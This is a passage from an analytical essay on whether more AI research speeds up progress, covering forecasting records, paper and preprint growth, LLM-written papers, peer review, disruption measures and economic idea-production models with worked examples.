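### From one year to thirty years

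A forecaster's good record over one year is much less useful for judging their forecast for 2055. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks. Epoch AI similarly found in the 2025 survey that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference.

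Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland expects human-level AI fairly soon, while the researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement, according to Epoch AI, is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so even a perfect forecast of the scores would not settle it.

Small errors also grow over time. If one forecaster expects a quantity to double every year and another expects it to grow by a factor of 2.2, their forecasts differ by 10 per cent after one year and by a factor of about 17 after thirty. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide the first-year difference. Over thirty years, the growth rate may also change because of a war, a shortage of chips or an unexpected discovery.

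Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, and domain experts gave 9 per cent. If he does not, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a tiny difference. But the same groups were much further apart on 2050, at 20.5 and 46 per cent, so their 2030 scores would be little evidence of who was right about 2050. Only five domain experts answered this question, so their median is unreliable.

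The wording of long-range questions adds further uncertainty. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 13 per cent that AGI would exist by 2070, lower than the chance they had given for 2050. Hadshar notes that the later question defined AGI differently, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the world just as much. Different numbers of people also answered the two questions. Describing advanced AI differently can move the answer by decades, as it did with AI Impacts' separate questions about tasks and occupations.

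Nobody can test long-range forecasting skill directly without waiting, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would show who notices changes in AI early and could identify early measures that predict later ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes combining such tournaments with new methods for long-term debates, because there is still no reliable way to weigh the competing claims. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030, when it will be possible for the first time to compare the same participants' accuracy at about three years and at eight.

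## Publication counts and studies of what papers contain

According to the growth argument, a larger research effort speeds up AI progress. The usual evidence is the rising number of AI papers. Testing the argument requires knowing how fast that number is growing and whether more papers bring more new ideas. Forecasting records can't provide this test because they only show how well people predict progress.

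### How fast the literature is growing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of statistics, counts about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, or 2.53 times as many. At that average rate, the number of papers doubles every 8.2 years (11 × ln 2 / ln 2.53). Growth in 2024 was 6.3 per cent, below the average of 8.8 per cent a year over the period. At the 2024 rate, the next doubling would take 11 years.

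Studies of preprints find much faster growth. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review, usually on arXiv for AI papers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, collected about 117,000 AI preprints from 1993 to 2019 and reported that the annual number rose tenfold roughly every six years, or doubled about every 1.8 years. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, by Mario Krenn and colleagues, gives a similar doubling time of about 23 months.

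Other figures in the same study imply slower growth. Tang and colleagues found that authors posted 3.8 AI preprints an hour in 2019, 148 times the rate in 1994. That is 7.2 doublings in 25 years, or one every 3.5 years, so the tenfold rule probably describes the later years better than the 1990s. The team calls this hourly rate "Innovation Speed", but it is only the annual count divided by the hours in a year, so it would rise just as much if every new preprint repeated an old one.

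Much of the difference between the eight-year and two-year estimates comes from the databases. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue that includes journal articles, conference papers, books and preprints. The preprint studies count only papers on arXiv, which few AI researchers used in the 1990s, so their figures reflect both growth in research and wider use of arXiv. If a field's output doubles from 1,000 papers to 2,000 while the share posted as preprints rises from 5 to 60 per cent, the number of preprints grows from 50 to 1,200, a 24-fold increase.

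AI's measured share of computer science papers also depends on how the papers are classified. Stanford HAI uses a program to sort papers by title and abstract, and puts the share at 40.9 per cent in 2024. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, also used OpenAlex but put it at more than 55 per cent in 2025. Their list of AI topics includes QR codes, currency recognition and a type of image encryption, which others might not count as AI.

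Conference submissions are growing at about the same rate as preprints. NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, received 3,240 submissions in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025. However, authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so the same paper can count several times. If every conference accepts a third of submissions and authors keep trying until they succeed, the average paper needs three submissions. If the acceptance rate falls to a quarter, it needs four, and total submissions rise by a third even if the number of papers stays the same.

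| What is counted | Period | Growth factor | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| AI preprints on arXiv | 1994–2019 | 148 | 3.5 |
| Submissions to NeurIPS | 2017–2025 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 34 | 2.8 |

The patent figures, also from Stanford HAI, are as hard to reconcile as the paper counts. Douglas and Verstyuk found that patents and publications both double about every ten years. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's personal essay, reports that the number of papers in most scientific disciplines has grown about 16-fold in fifty years, which means it doubled every 12.5 years. On the broadest count, AI research is therefore growing faster than science in general, but not dramatically. The claim that AI research "doubles every two years" applies to preprints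 in a particular period.

### Papers written with language models

Since late 2022, language models have made papers much easier to write, so the number of papers can now rise without a matching rise in research. Researchers estimate how much of the text models have written by measuring how often words that models favour appear in it. Real estimates combine many words, but the method can be shown with one. If people use a word in 1 sentence per 1,000, models use it in 11, and it appears in 3.2 sentences per 1,000 in new papers, then models probably wrote or rewrote about (3.2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 22 per cent, of the sentences in those papers.

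*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites an estimate of this kind, based on about 1.12 million papers, that put the share in computer science at roughly 22 per cent in September 2024. It also cites a study of 7.3 million papers from four large publishers, in which text with some influence from language models rose from about 12 per cent in 2023 to 57 per cent in 2025. The second study used a much broader definition, so the two results do not show a rise from 22 to 57 per cent.

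Researchers who use language models also seem to write more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million preprints and found that authors' output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent after they started using a model, depending on their field and background. They counted an author as a user from the first month one of that author's abstracts looked machine-written.

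Thomas Renault, Antonin Bergeaud and Clément Bosquet objected to this rule. If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written abstracts, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 5 per cent chance of a false flag, while one who posts four has a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴). The supposed starting date therefore tends to fall in a busy month, which makes output appear to jump. The critics found that the rule produced a rise even with placebo labels unrelated to language models. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this selection problem and defends the original link, so the size of the effect remains in dispute.

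The extra papers are not necessarily good ones. Complex writing used to go with better papers, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with language models, it went with worse ones. In the same study, researchers who used the models cited more varied work, including books and younger, less-cited papers, which is some evidence against the idea that language models send everyone to the same sources. More worryingly, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023 (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*).

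In September 2026, authors submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv across all subjects, the most in any month so far. From 1 October, the site limited each person to two new submissions a month because of an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The limit will probably reduce future counts even if researchers work as before, and a forecaster could mistake that drop for a slowdown in research.

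Language models have so far changed what papers contain less than how many are published. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. The frequency of some words shifted, but most trends from before 2023 continued. A fall in the diversity of topics in biomedicine came largely from journals standardising the format of their articles.

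### Strain on peer review

Every submission also needs reviewers. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews of 26,731 submissions to 45 conferences and workshops from 2017 to 2025. Reviewers rate their own confidence, and the average rating fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a common scale from 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues suggest that many newcomers have become reviewers and that organisers struggle to match each paper with an expert.

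Changes in the mix of conferences may explain some of this fall. All the reviews from before 2021 come from one conference, ICLR, and most of the other events enter the data in 2023 or later. If reviewers at the added events tend to give lower ratings, the average will fall even if nobody has become less confident.

Less confident reviewers do not necessarily make worse decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 26 per cent of the papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021, so reviewing was no more arbitrary even though submissions had grown more than fivefold. But it was quite arbitrary in both years, since each committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. Neither experiment covers the period since language models came into wide use.

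Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this policy with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers a round while the others submit about two. If everyone is equally available to review, the prolific five make up 5 per cent of the reviewing pool. If reviewing is strongly tied to submitting, their share rises to about a third, before reviewers are matched to topics. Accepted papers then cluster around the tastes of those five. But the simulation measures a paper's quality by how close it stays to its author's expertise, and it penalises straying from that expertise far less than differing from a reviewer's taste, which carries 7.5 times the penalty. Lu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of what could happen, not as a prediction.

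### Attention in very large fields

Growth in research could slow progress if researchers cannot keep up with what their colleagues publish. Johan Chu and James Evans tested this idea in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). They examined how citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects changed as a field published more papers each year.

In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, 11.9 per cent at 50,000 and 16.7 per cent at 100,000. In large fields generally, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to join it. Chu and Evans argue that readers who face too many papers rely on well-known ones, so a promising new idea may never get enough attention.

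Fields grow over time, so other changes in the same decades could explain part of the pattern. For example, search engines that list famous papers first would also concentrate citations. A citation measures attention, and researchers can keep citing an old paper while making good progress with the method it describes.

AI is an awkward case for the theory because it is one of the largest research fields in the world, yet it has replaced its best-known papers quickly. Microsoft researchers described the network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest in a paper that became the most-cited of the twenty-first century, according to *Nature*'s 2025 ranking. The 2017 transformer paper spread almost as fast. Both papers fit Chu and Evans's expectation that the few new papers to break through in a large field would do so suddenly instead of gradually gathering readers. But crowding evidently did not stop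 AI researchers from noticing two very important ideas.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk asked whether new papers replace older work or build on it. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index. For a given paper, it sorts later papers into those that cite only that paper (a), those that cite both it and its references (b), and those that cite only its references (c):

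CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A score of 1 means that all the later papers that cite the paper cite none of its references. If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 30 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, the score is (10 − 30)/100, or −0.2. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences.

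Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year. The average fell because scientists published far more papers that were less disruptive, so the decline does not necessarily mean that science is running out of new ideas. It would suggest that more research only maintains the old pace of breakthroughs, which would refute the claim that breakthroughs rise in proportion to papers.

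Even the fall in the average may be partly due to errors in the data. If a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Suppose this happens to 10 per cent of old papers and 1 per cent of new ones, and all other papers score zero. The average then falls from 0.10 to 0.01, a 90 per cent decline caused entirely by missing references. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that papers recorded without references caused most of the reported decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for these papers.

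Another problem is that longer reference lists push a paper's score down, because later authors have more chances to cite one of the listed works if there are 60 of them than if there are 15. Alexander Petersen and colleagues have criticised the index for this reason. In a sample of 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences, the average number of references and the average number of authors both rose between the early 1980s and 2023.

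Teams may have grown because AI researchers now need more knowledge before they can contribute anything new, so they have to specialise and work together. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. It would help explain why each additional researcher achieves less. But researchers may also add co-authors because employers expect longer publication lists, and they may cite more papers because search tools make it easy.

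Recent changes in team size are inconclusive. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science teams in Asia have been growing faster since language models appeared. But in mathematics, single-author submissions rose by 54.7 per cent in 2026 while all submissions rose by 33.6 per cent, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*. A mathematician with a good language model may need a co-author less, even if the problems are just as hard.

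Castellacci and colleagues observe that papers per researcher have risen sharply, but measures of novelty and disruption have not shown similar gains. They call this difference the "production-progress gap", a term from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to widen it by speeding up the writing of papers without removing the obstacles to discovery.

### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

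AI might also affect which questions scientists choose. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and checked its labels against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

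Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues gave each paper 768 coordinates, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together, and then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that their authors worked in parallel and took little notice of each other's work.

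AI methods need data, and Hao and colleagues found that scientists used them most in areas that already had plenty. Scientists could therefore neglect questions with little data. But the study compares AI papers with other papers, and doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers can be less varied than other papers and still add to the topics science covers. The total range shrinks only if scientists abandon other topics to write them.

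Hao and colleagues also found a small effect in the opposite direction, in that the later papers that built on any one AI paper were 3.46 per cent more spread out than those that built on a non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and they left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop most AI methods. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether AI research itself is running short of ideas.

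### Concentration in computer science

Lu and colleagues argue that each AI breakthrough attracts so much attention that researchers neglect other ideas that might lead to the next one. Their data cover 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each abstract, they picked the ten most distinctive words, those that appear often in that abstract but rarely in others from the same year. They measured how unevenly papers were spread across these keywords.

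The measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If n keywords appear in x₁, x₂, …, xₙ papers, in order from the rarest to the most common, the coefficient is:

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / [n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)] − (n + 1)/n

It is zero if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a single keyword out of very many appears in almost all the papers. An example with four keywords gives a sense of the scale:

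| Papers with each keyword | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 28, 42 | 0.26 |
| 6, 18, 30, 46 | 0.33 |

In the real data, the coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. The last two rows of the example show that an increase like this is noticeable but leaves plenty of variety in a field.

The number of papers can also affect the coefficient. Distinctive words are often rare, so in a small sample most of them might appear only once, which gives a coefficient close to zero. If half the words in a larger sample from the same field appear once and half appear three times, the coefficient is 0.25, although the range of topics has not changed. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 5 and 15 keywords per abstract, but this does not test the effect of the number of papers. Still, the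 coefficient stayed flat for decades while computer science grew, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the sudden rise in 2017. Comparing equally large samples from each year would be a better test.

Like the keywords, researchers have shifted towards AI. Lu and colleagues sorted computer scientists into AI, systems and theory by what they mostly published each year, and recorded 918,862 moves between these areas, about 54 per cent of them into AI. Lu and colleagues describe the typical newcomer as mid-career, with the chance of moving highest at an age of 31.8. But they define age as years since a person's first publication, so the peak comes more than three decades into a career.

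### Counting nouns as ideas

Lu and colleagues track the rise and fall of ideas by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as new the first year it is established, and as dead after three consecutive years when it is not. The share of new nouns rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, and declined after each rise.

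Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure new ideas. "Transformer", "attention" and "token" were all in use in computing or engineering long before 2017, so the most important AI idea of that year may not have introduced a new noun. The method also counts a new product name as an idea if enough papers mention it, and the fixed threshold of ten papers is easier to reach in a year with 500,000 papers than in one with 50,000. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, which helps because a phrase such as "large language model" can be new even though each of its words is old.

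Lu and colleagues next fitted a curve to the number of living ideas in each of three periods: before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017. In ecology, this curve describes an animal population that grows quickly, then levels off at a ceiling as it runs out of food. After a certain year, the model allows the number of ideas to fall further below the curve by a constant percentage each year. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the later fall was modest after AlexNet and steep after the transformer. From this, they conclude that each wave of ideas runs out sooner than the last.

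The data are too thin to support this conclusion. The curve has six adjustable numbers, and the middle period contains only about six annual values, so the curve could fit almost any pattern there. In the latest wave, the number of living ideas could also appear to fall at the end because the data are incomplete. A noun needs ten papers in the following year to count as established, and the data come from December 2025, when the catalogue probably did not yet contain all of that year's papers. Some nouns that researchers were still using in 2024 would therefore fail the test. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

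They did find similar rises and falls in structural biology, after a breakthrough in electron microscopy and again after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to computer science, although the same noun-counting method produced both results. The studies of concentration are also less independent than they look, because Evans co-wrote this one, Hao and colleagues' study, and the 2021 paper with Chu.

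Even if attention has narrowed, progress has not obviously suffered. The concentration began in 2017, and language models improved enormously over the next eight years. Having many people work on one promising method can be a good way to develop it. The danger is that the method later stops improving when few researchers have kept working on alternatives. Alexander's guess that laboratories would need only a few months to try other approaches assumes that good ones already exist. If Lu and colleagues are right, the delay could be much longer, but nobody can test this until the current methods stall.

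### Improvements that vanished under fair comparison

Some papers report progress that did not happen. A typical machine-learning paper introduces a method and shows that it scores higher than earlier ones on a benchmark. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a newsletter article based on reporting by *Science News*, describes four areas in which the improvement disappeared once someone compared the methods fairly:

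- **Pruning**, which removes unneeded connections from a neural network, had not improved in a decade, according to researchers at MIT. Papers had used inconsistent measures and benchmarks.
- **Document search** had newer models that did no better on a standard test than a method from 2009. Their authors had compared them with weak alternatives.
- **Image generation** with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to detect the fakes, had also seen less progress than claimed. The original version did as well as later ones when researchers spent more computation on finding good settings for it.
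- **Language modelling** had newer designs that lost to a network type from 1997 after researchers adjusted the older network's settings.

Researchers can get such results without any dishonesty if they put more effort into the new method than the old one. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and changing the settings moves either score up or down by about one point. A researcher who tries the new method with 50 settings and reports the best will get a score about 2.2 points above its average. If the researcher runs the old method only once, the new one will usually seem better. Thousands of papers could each report a small gain in this way without any real improvement in the field's methods.

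People found these cases because they suspected a problem, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common false improvements are. The field also advanced despite them. The transformer replaced the 1997 network type in language modelling because it made much better use of large amounts of text and computing power. Progress seems to depend on a few results like this one, and the total number of papers is a poor predictor of how many more of them there will be.

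### Papers and measured capability

In 2024, growth in AI papers fell to 6.3 per cent by Stanford HAI's count, while Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster than before. If the number of papers predicted AI progress, the two should speed up and slow down together, perhaps with a delay.

One year of data is weak evidence. Catalogues often add papers late, and the share of AI papers with no known country jumped to 39 per cent in 2024, which Stanford HAI thinks probably reflects changes in the records. The trend also depends on which papers are counted. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by 27 per cent that year, from 12,343 to 15,671. Someone could cite the conference figures to argue that papers and capabilities rise together, or the catalogue to argue the opposite, so paper counts are not much use for forecasting breakthroughs.

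Most papers also come from people who don't build the leading AI systems. Among 2024 papers whose authors' employers are known, universities produced 68 per cent and companies 11.5 per cent. But companies built 87 of the 95 AI models from 2025 that Epoch AI considers notable, and universities built only one by themselves. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Recent papers are still gaining citations, so these counts may change, but the fall fits a broader move towards secrecy. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

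Reasoning models illustrate the effect on paper counts. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1 in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek described a comparable method, which other researchers could then study and extend. Anyone who followed only the published research would have seen this breakthrough months late, and many of the papers about it resulted from the advance rather than causing it.

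The weak link between papers and capabilities does not show that research has little value. Suppose 1,000 researchers write two papers each a year, and 200 of them then join companies that publish nothing. The number of papers falls from 2,000 to 1,600, although the number of researchers hasn't changed. If the companies also give them far more computing power, progress could speed up while fewer papers are published. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, which is much faster than any count of papers.

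## Economic estimates of what more research buys

Economists usually start with spending, because paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. They add up what companies and governments spend on improving a technology and compare the total with a direct measure of the improvement, such as the number of transistors on a chip. This shows whether extra research has brought a matching amount of extra progress.

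### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of graduates, rather than by counting people. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as additional researchers, and a less able researcher on a low salary counts as less than one.

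The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law. For nearly fifty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort at the main chip firms rose more than 18-fold, yet the growth rate stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, the number of transistors would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

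The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which spending counts as semiconductor research. Bloom and colleagues found an eight-fold fall when they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and a 26-fold fall when they used a broader count.

For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Most of the crops and medical fields in the study show a similar decline. By one measure, though, research on cotton became more productive, and cancer research did so from 1975 to the mid-1980s before its productivity fell. A few years of rising productivity therefore do not show that a field has escaped diminishing returns.

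Economists disagree about whether percentage growth is the right measure. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

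Measuring research output by the number of transistors added, instead of by the growth rate, can reverse the result. If transistor counts double every two years for the 43 years after 1971, they rise about three million-fold, and so does the number added each year. With 18 times as many researchers, research productivity falls 18-fold by the growth rate but rises about 165,000-fold by the number of transistors added.

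Percentage growth is probably the better choice for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every tenfold increase in training compute. If multiplying compute by the same factor produces roughly the same gain in capability each time, the useful question is how much research each multiplication takes.

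### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that links the rate of progress to the amount of research and to what people already know. A common version is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research input and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is less than 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because two teams make the same discovery. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

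The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, their percentage growth halves each time the level of technology doubles. This is called the "fishing out" effect, because the fish that are easiest to catch in a pond are caught first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy. The value of β comes from long-run growth data, but λ is largely an assumption. Bloom and colleagues normally set λ at 1 and use 0.75 as a check on their results, noting that economists have not agreed on a value.

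Suppose that research input grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent. Research input then suddenly doubles, after which it goes back to growing by 4 per cent. The growth rate of technology jumps by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, but the gain fades:

| Time | Growth of technology per year |
|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 1.25% |
| Immediately after | 2.10% |
| 10 years later | 1.79% |
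| 20 years later | 1.61% |
| 50 years later | 1.37% |

Growth eventually returns to 1.25 per cent, but technology remains about 24 per cent more advanced than it would have been, a lead of about 17 years. Research growing at 4 per cent a year would double in the same time, so the sudden doubling only brings forward progress that would have happened anyway.

If research, S, instead grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that rate, or 0.31 times with these values. When research grows by 4 per cent, technology grows by 1.25 per cent, and when research grows by 8 per cent, technology grows by 2.5 per cent.

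This is a serious problem for the usual growth argument. Suppose a breakthrough arrives every time A has risen tenfold. If research grows at a constant exponential rate, so does A, and the breakthroughs arrive at equal intervals. The intervals shorten only while progress is adjusting to a faster growth rate of research.

Progress can still accelerate if research grows fast enough. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner, because more people work in parallel and shared methods save them from repeating earlier work. But making technology immediately advance ten times as fast would require research input to jump about 21-fold. Research input would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year to hold that pace, for a total increase of about 620-fold over a decade.

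These figures describe the economy, and β varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate it at 3.4 for the US economy, up to 7.2 for corn and 0.2 for chips (all with λ = 1). The estimate for chips is low, even though research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year, because chips were improving by 35 per cent a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. Productivity fell quickly because firms kept adding researchers and the technology advanced so fast. A fall in AI research productivity could have the same cause, so it would not show that the field was running out of ideas.

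### What the estimates for AI show

Applying this method to AI requires a measure of progress. Benchmark scores can make research look less productive merely because the tests are nearly saturated. Many researchers instead measure algorithmic progress, which is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If this year's method needs a third as much compute as last year's, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

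A 2020 estimate put the doubling time for efficiency in image recognition at 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate was consistent with this, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 4 to 25 months. Efficiency would grow eightfold each year if it doubled every 4 months, and by about 40 per cent if it doubled every 25.

Estimates for language models also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures from teams led by Anson Ho, Hans Gundlach and Parker Whitfill, along with a later estimate by Ho:

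| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and co-authors, 2025 | Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Gundlach and co-authors, 2025 | Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
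| Ho, 2026 | All stages of development | 10-fold | 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of development, of which pre-training is only one. The method also leaves a lot of room for error, because researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. Instead, they take the total improvement in AI, subtract the part that extra compute should explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress, and those figures are uncertain for models released since 2024.

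A narrower measure avoids some of these problems. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700, or 2.5 a year. But this measure covers only one small model and one kind of performance, so it would miss most of the improvement in reasoning models.

Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 1, compared with 0.31 in the economy-wide example and about 5 for chips. AI research therefore seems to have been fairly productive, but its progress appears to have required an extraordinary increase in effort.

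That increase cannot last if it has to come from people. A company with 5,000 staff that tripled its workforce every year would employ nearly 11 million people after seven years. With a ratio of 1, if growth in research input fell to 30 per cent a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies of software and AI algorithms which conclude that existing progress does not make further progress easy enough to sustain growth without more input.

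Douglas and Verstyuk come to a different picture with a simpler equation:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

In this equation, K is US computing capacity, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is a productivity term with no trend. Doubling the number of workers raises output by 74 per cent, doubling computing capacity raises it by 15 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. If computing capacity doubled every two years, that alone would double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have grown.

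Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the accounts of US firms that sell research and development, rather than fitting them to AI's history. In a competitive market, an input's share of income should equal its exponent, and pay makes up about 80 per cent of these firms' value added. The resulting curve accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because two series that both grow exponentially for decades will match closely if their growth rates are similar.

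Benchmark performance fits the model less well. The team's own index, which combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets, doubled every two and a half to three years. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the model assumes AI's share of all computing is constant, but that share has grown. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

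Douglas and Verstyuk add that the AI winters do not look like outliers. If progress continued through them, a funding slump would be a poor guide to technical obstacles. But their series has only one value per decade before 2000, so a slump from 1974 to 1980 could fall almost entirely between two data points. K and L also cover computing in general, so a cut in spending on AI alone would barely change them.

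AI research could still have diminishing returns despite the steady productivity in this model, because the model counts every paper equally, however little it adds. Each researcher could keep writing the same number of papers while each further gain on a benchmark required more researchers.

### Why researchers and compute are hard to separate

The growth argument is about researchers, so it matters how much of AI's progress came from them and how much from chips. The exponent of 0.8 in Douglas and Verstyuk's model would make researchers by far the more important input, and doubling their number would raise output by 74 per cent. But AI developers' spending suggests that researchers matter less than this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With an exponent of one third, doubling the number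 of researchers would raise output by 26 per cent.

Past growth can't show which is right. If staff, compute and output all triple every year, any pair of exponents that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. An exponent of 0.8 for staff and 0.2 for compute fits because 3^0.8 × 3^0.2 = 3, and exponents of one third and two thirds fit equally well. Telling them apart would require data on companies that added many researchers but few chips, or the reverse. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for such differences using changes in the relative prices of people and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

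Companies use compute first to test ideas and then to train the final model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that the public never saw. A new method may therefore have taken thousands of failed trials on expensive chips to discover, even though it later appears in the statistics as algorithmic progress.

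Gundlach's results add a further complication, since they suggest that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some methods may be useful only to developers with enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In an extreme alternative it is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the compute:

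| Change | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Double both | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
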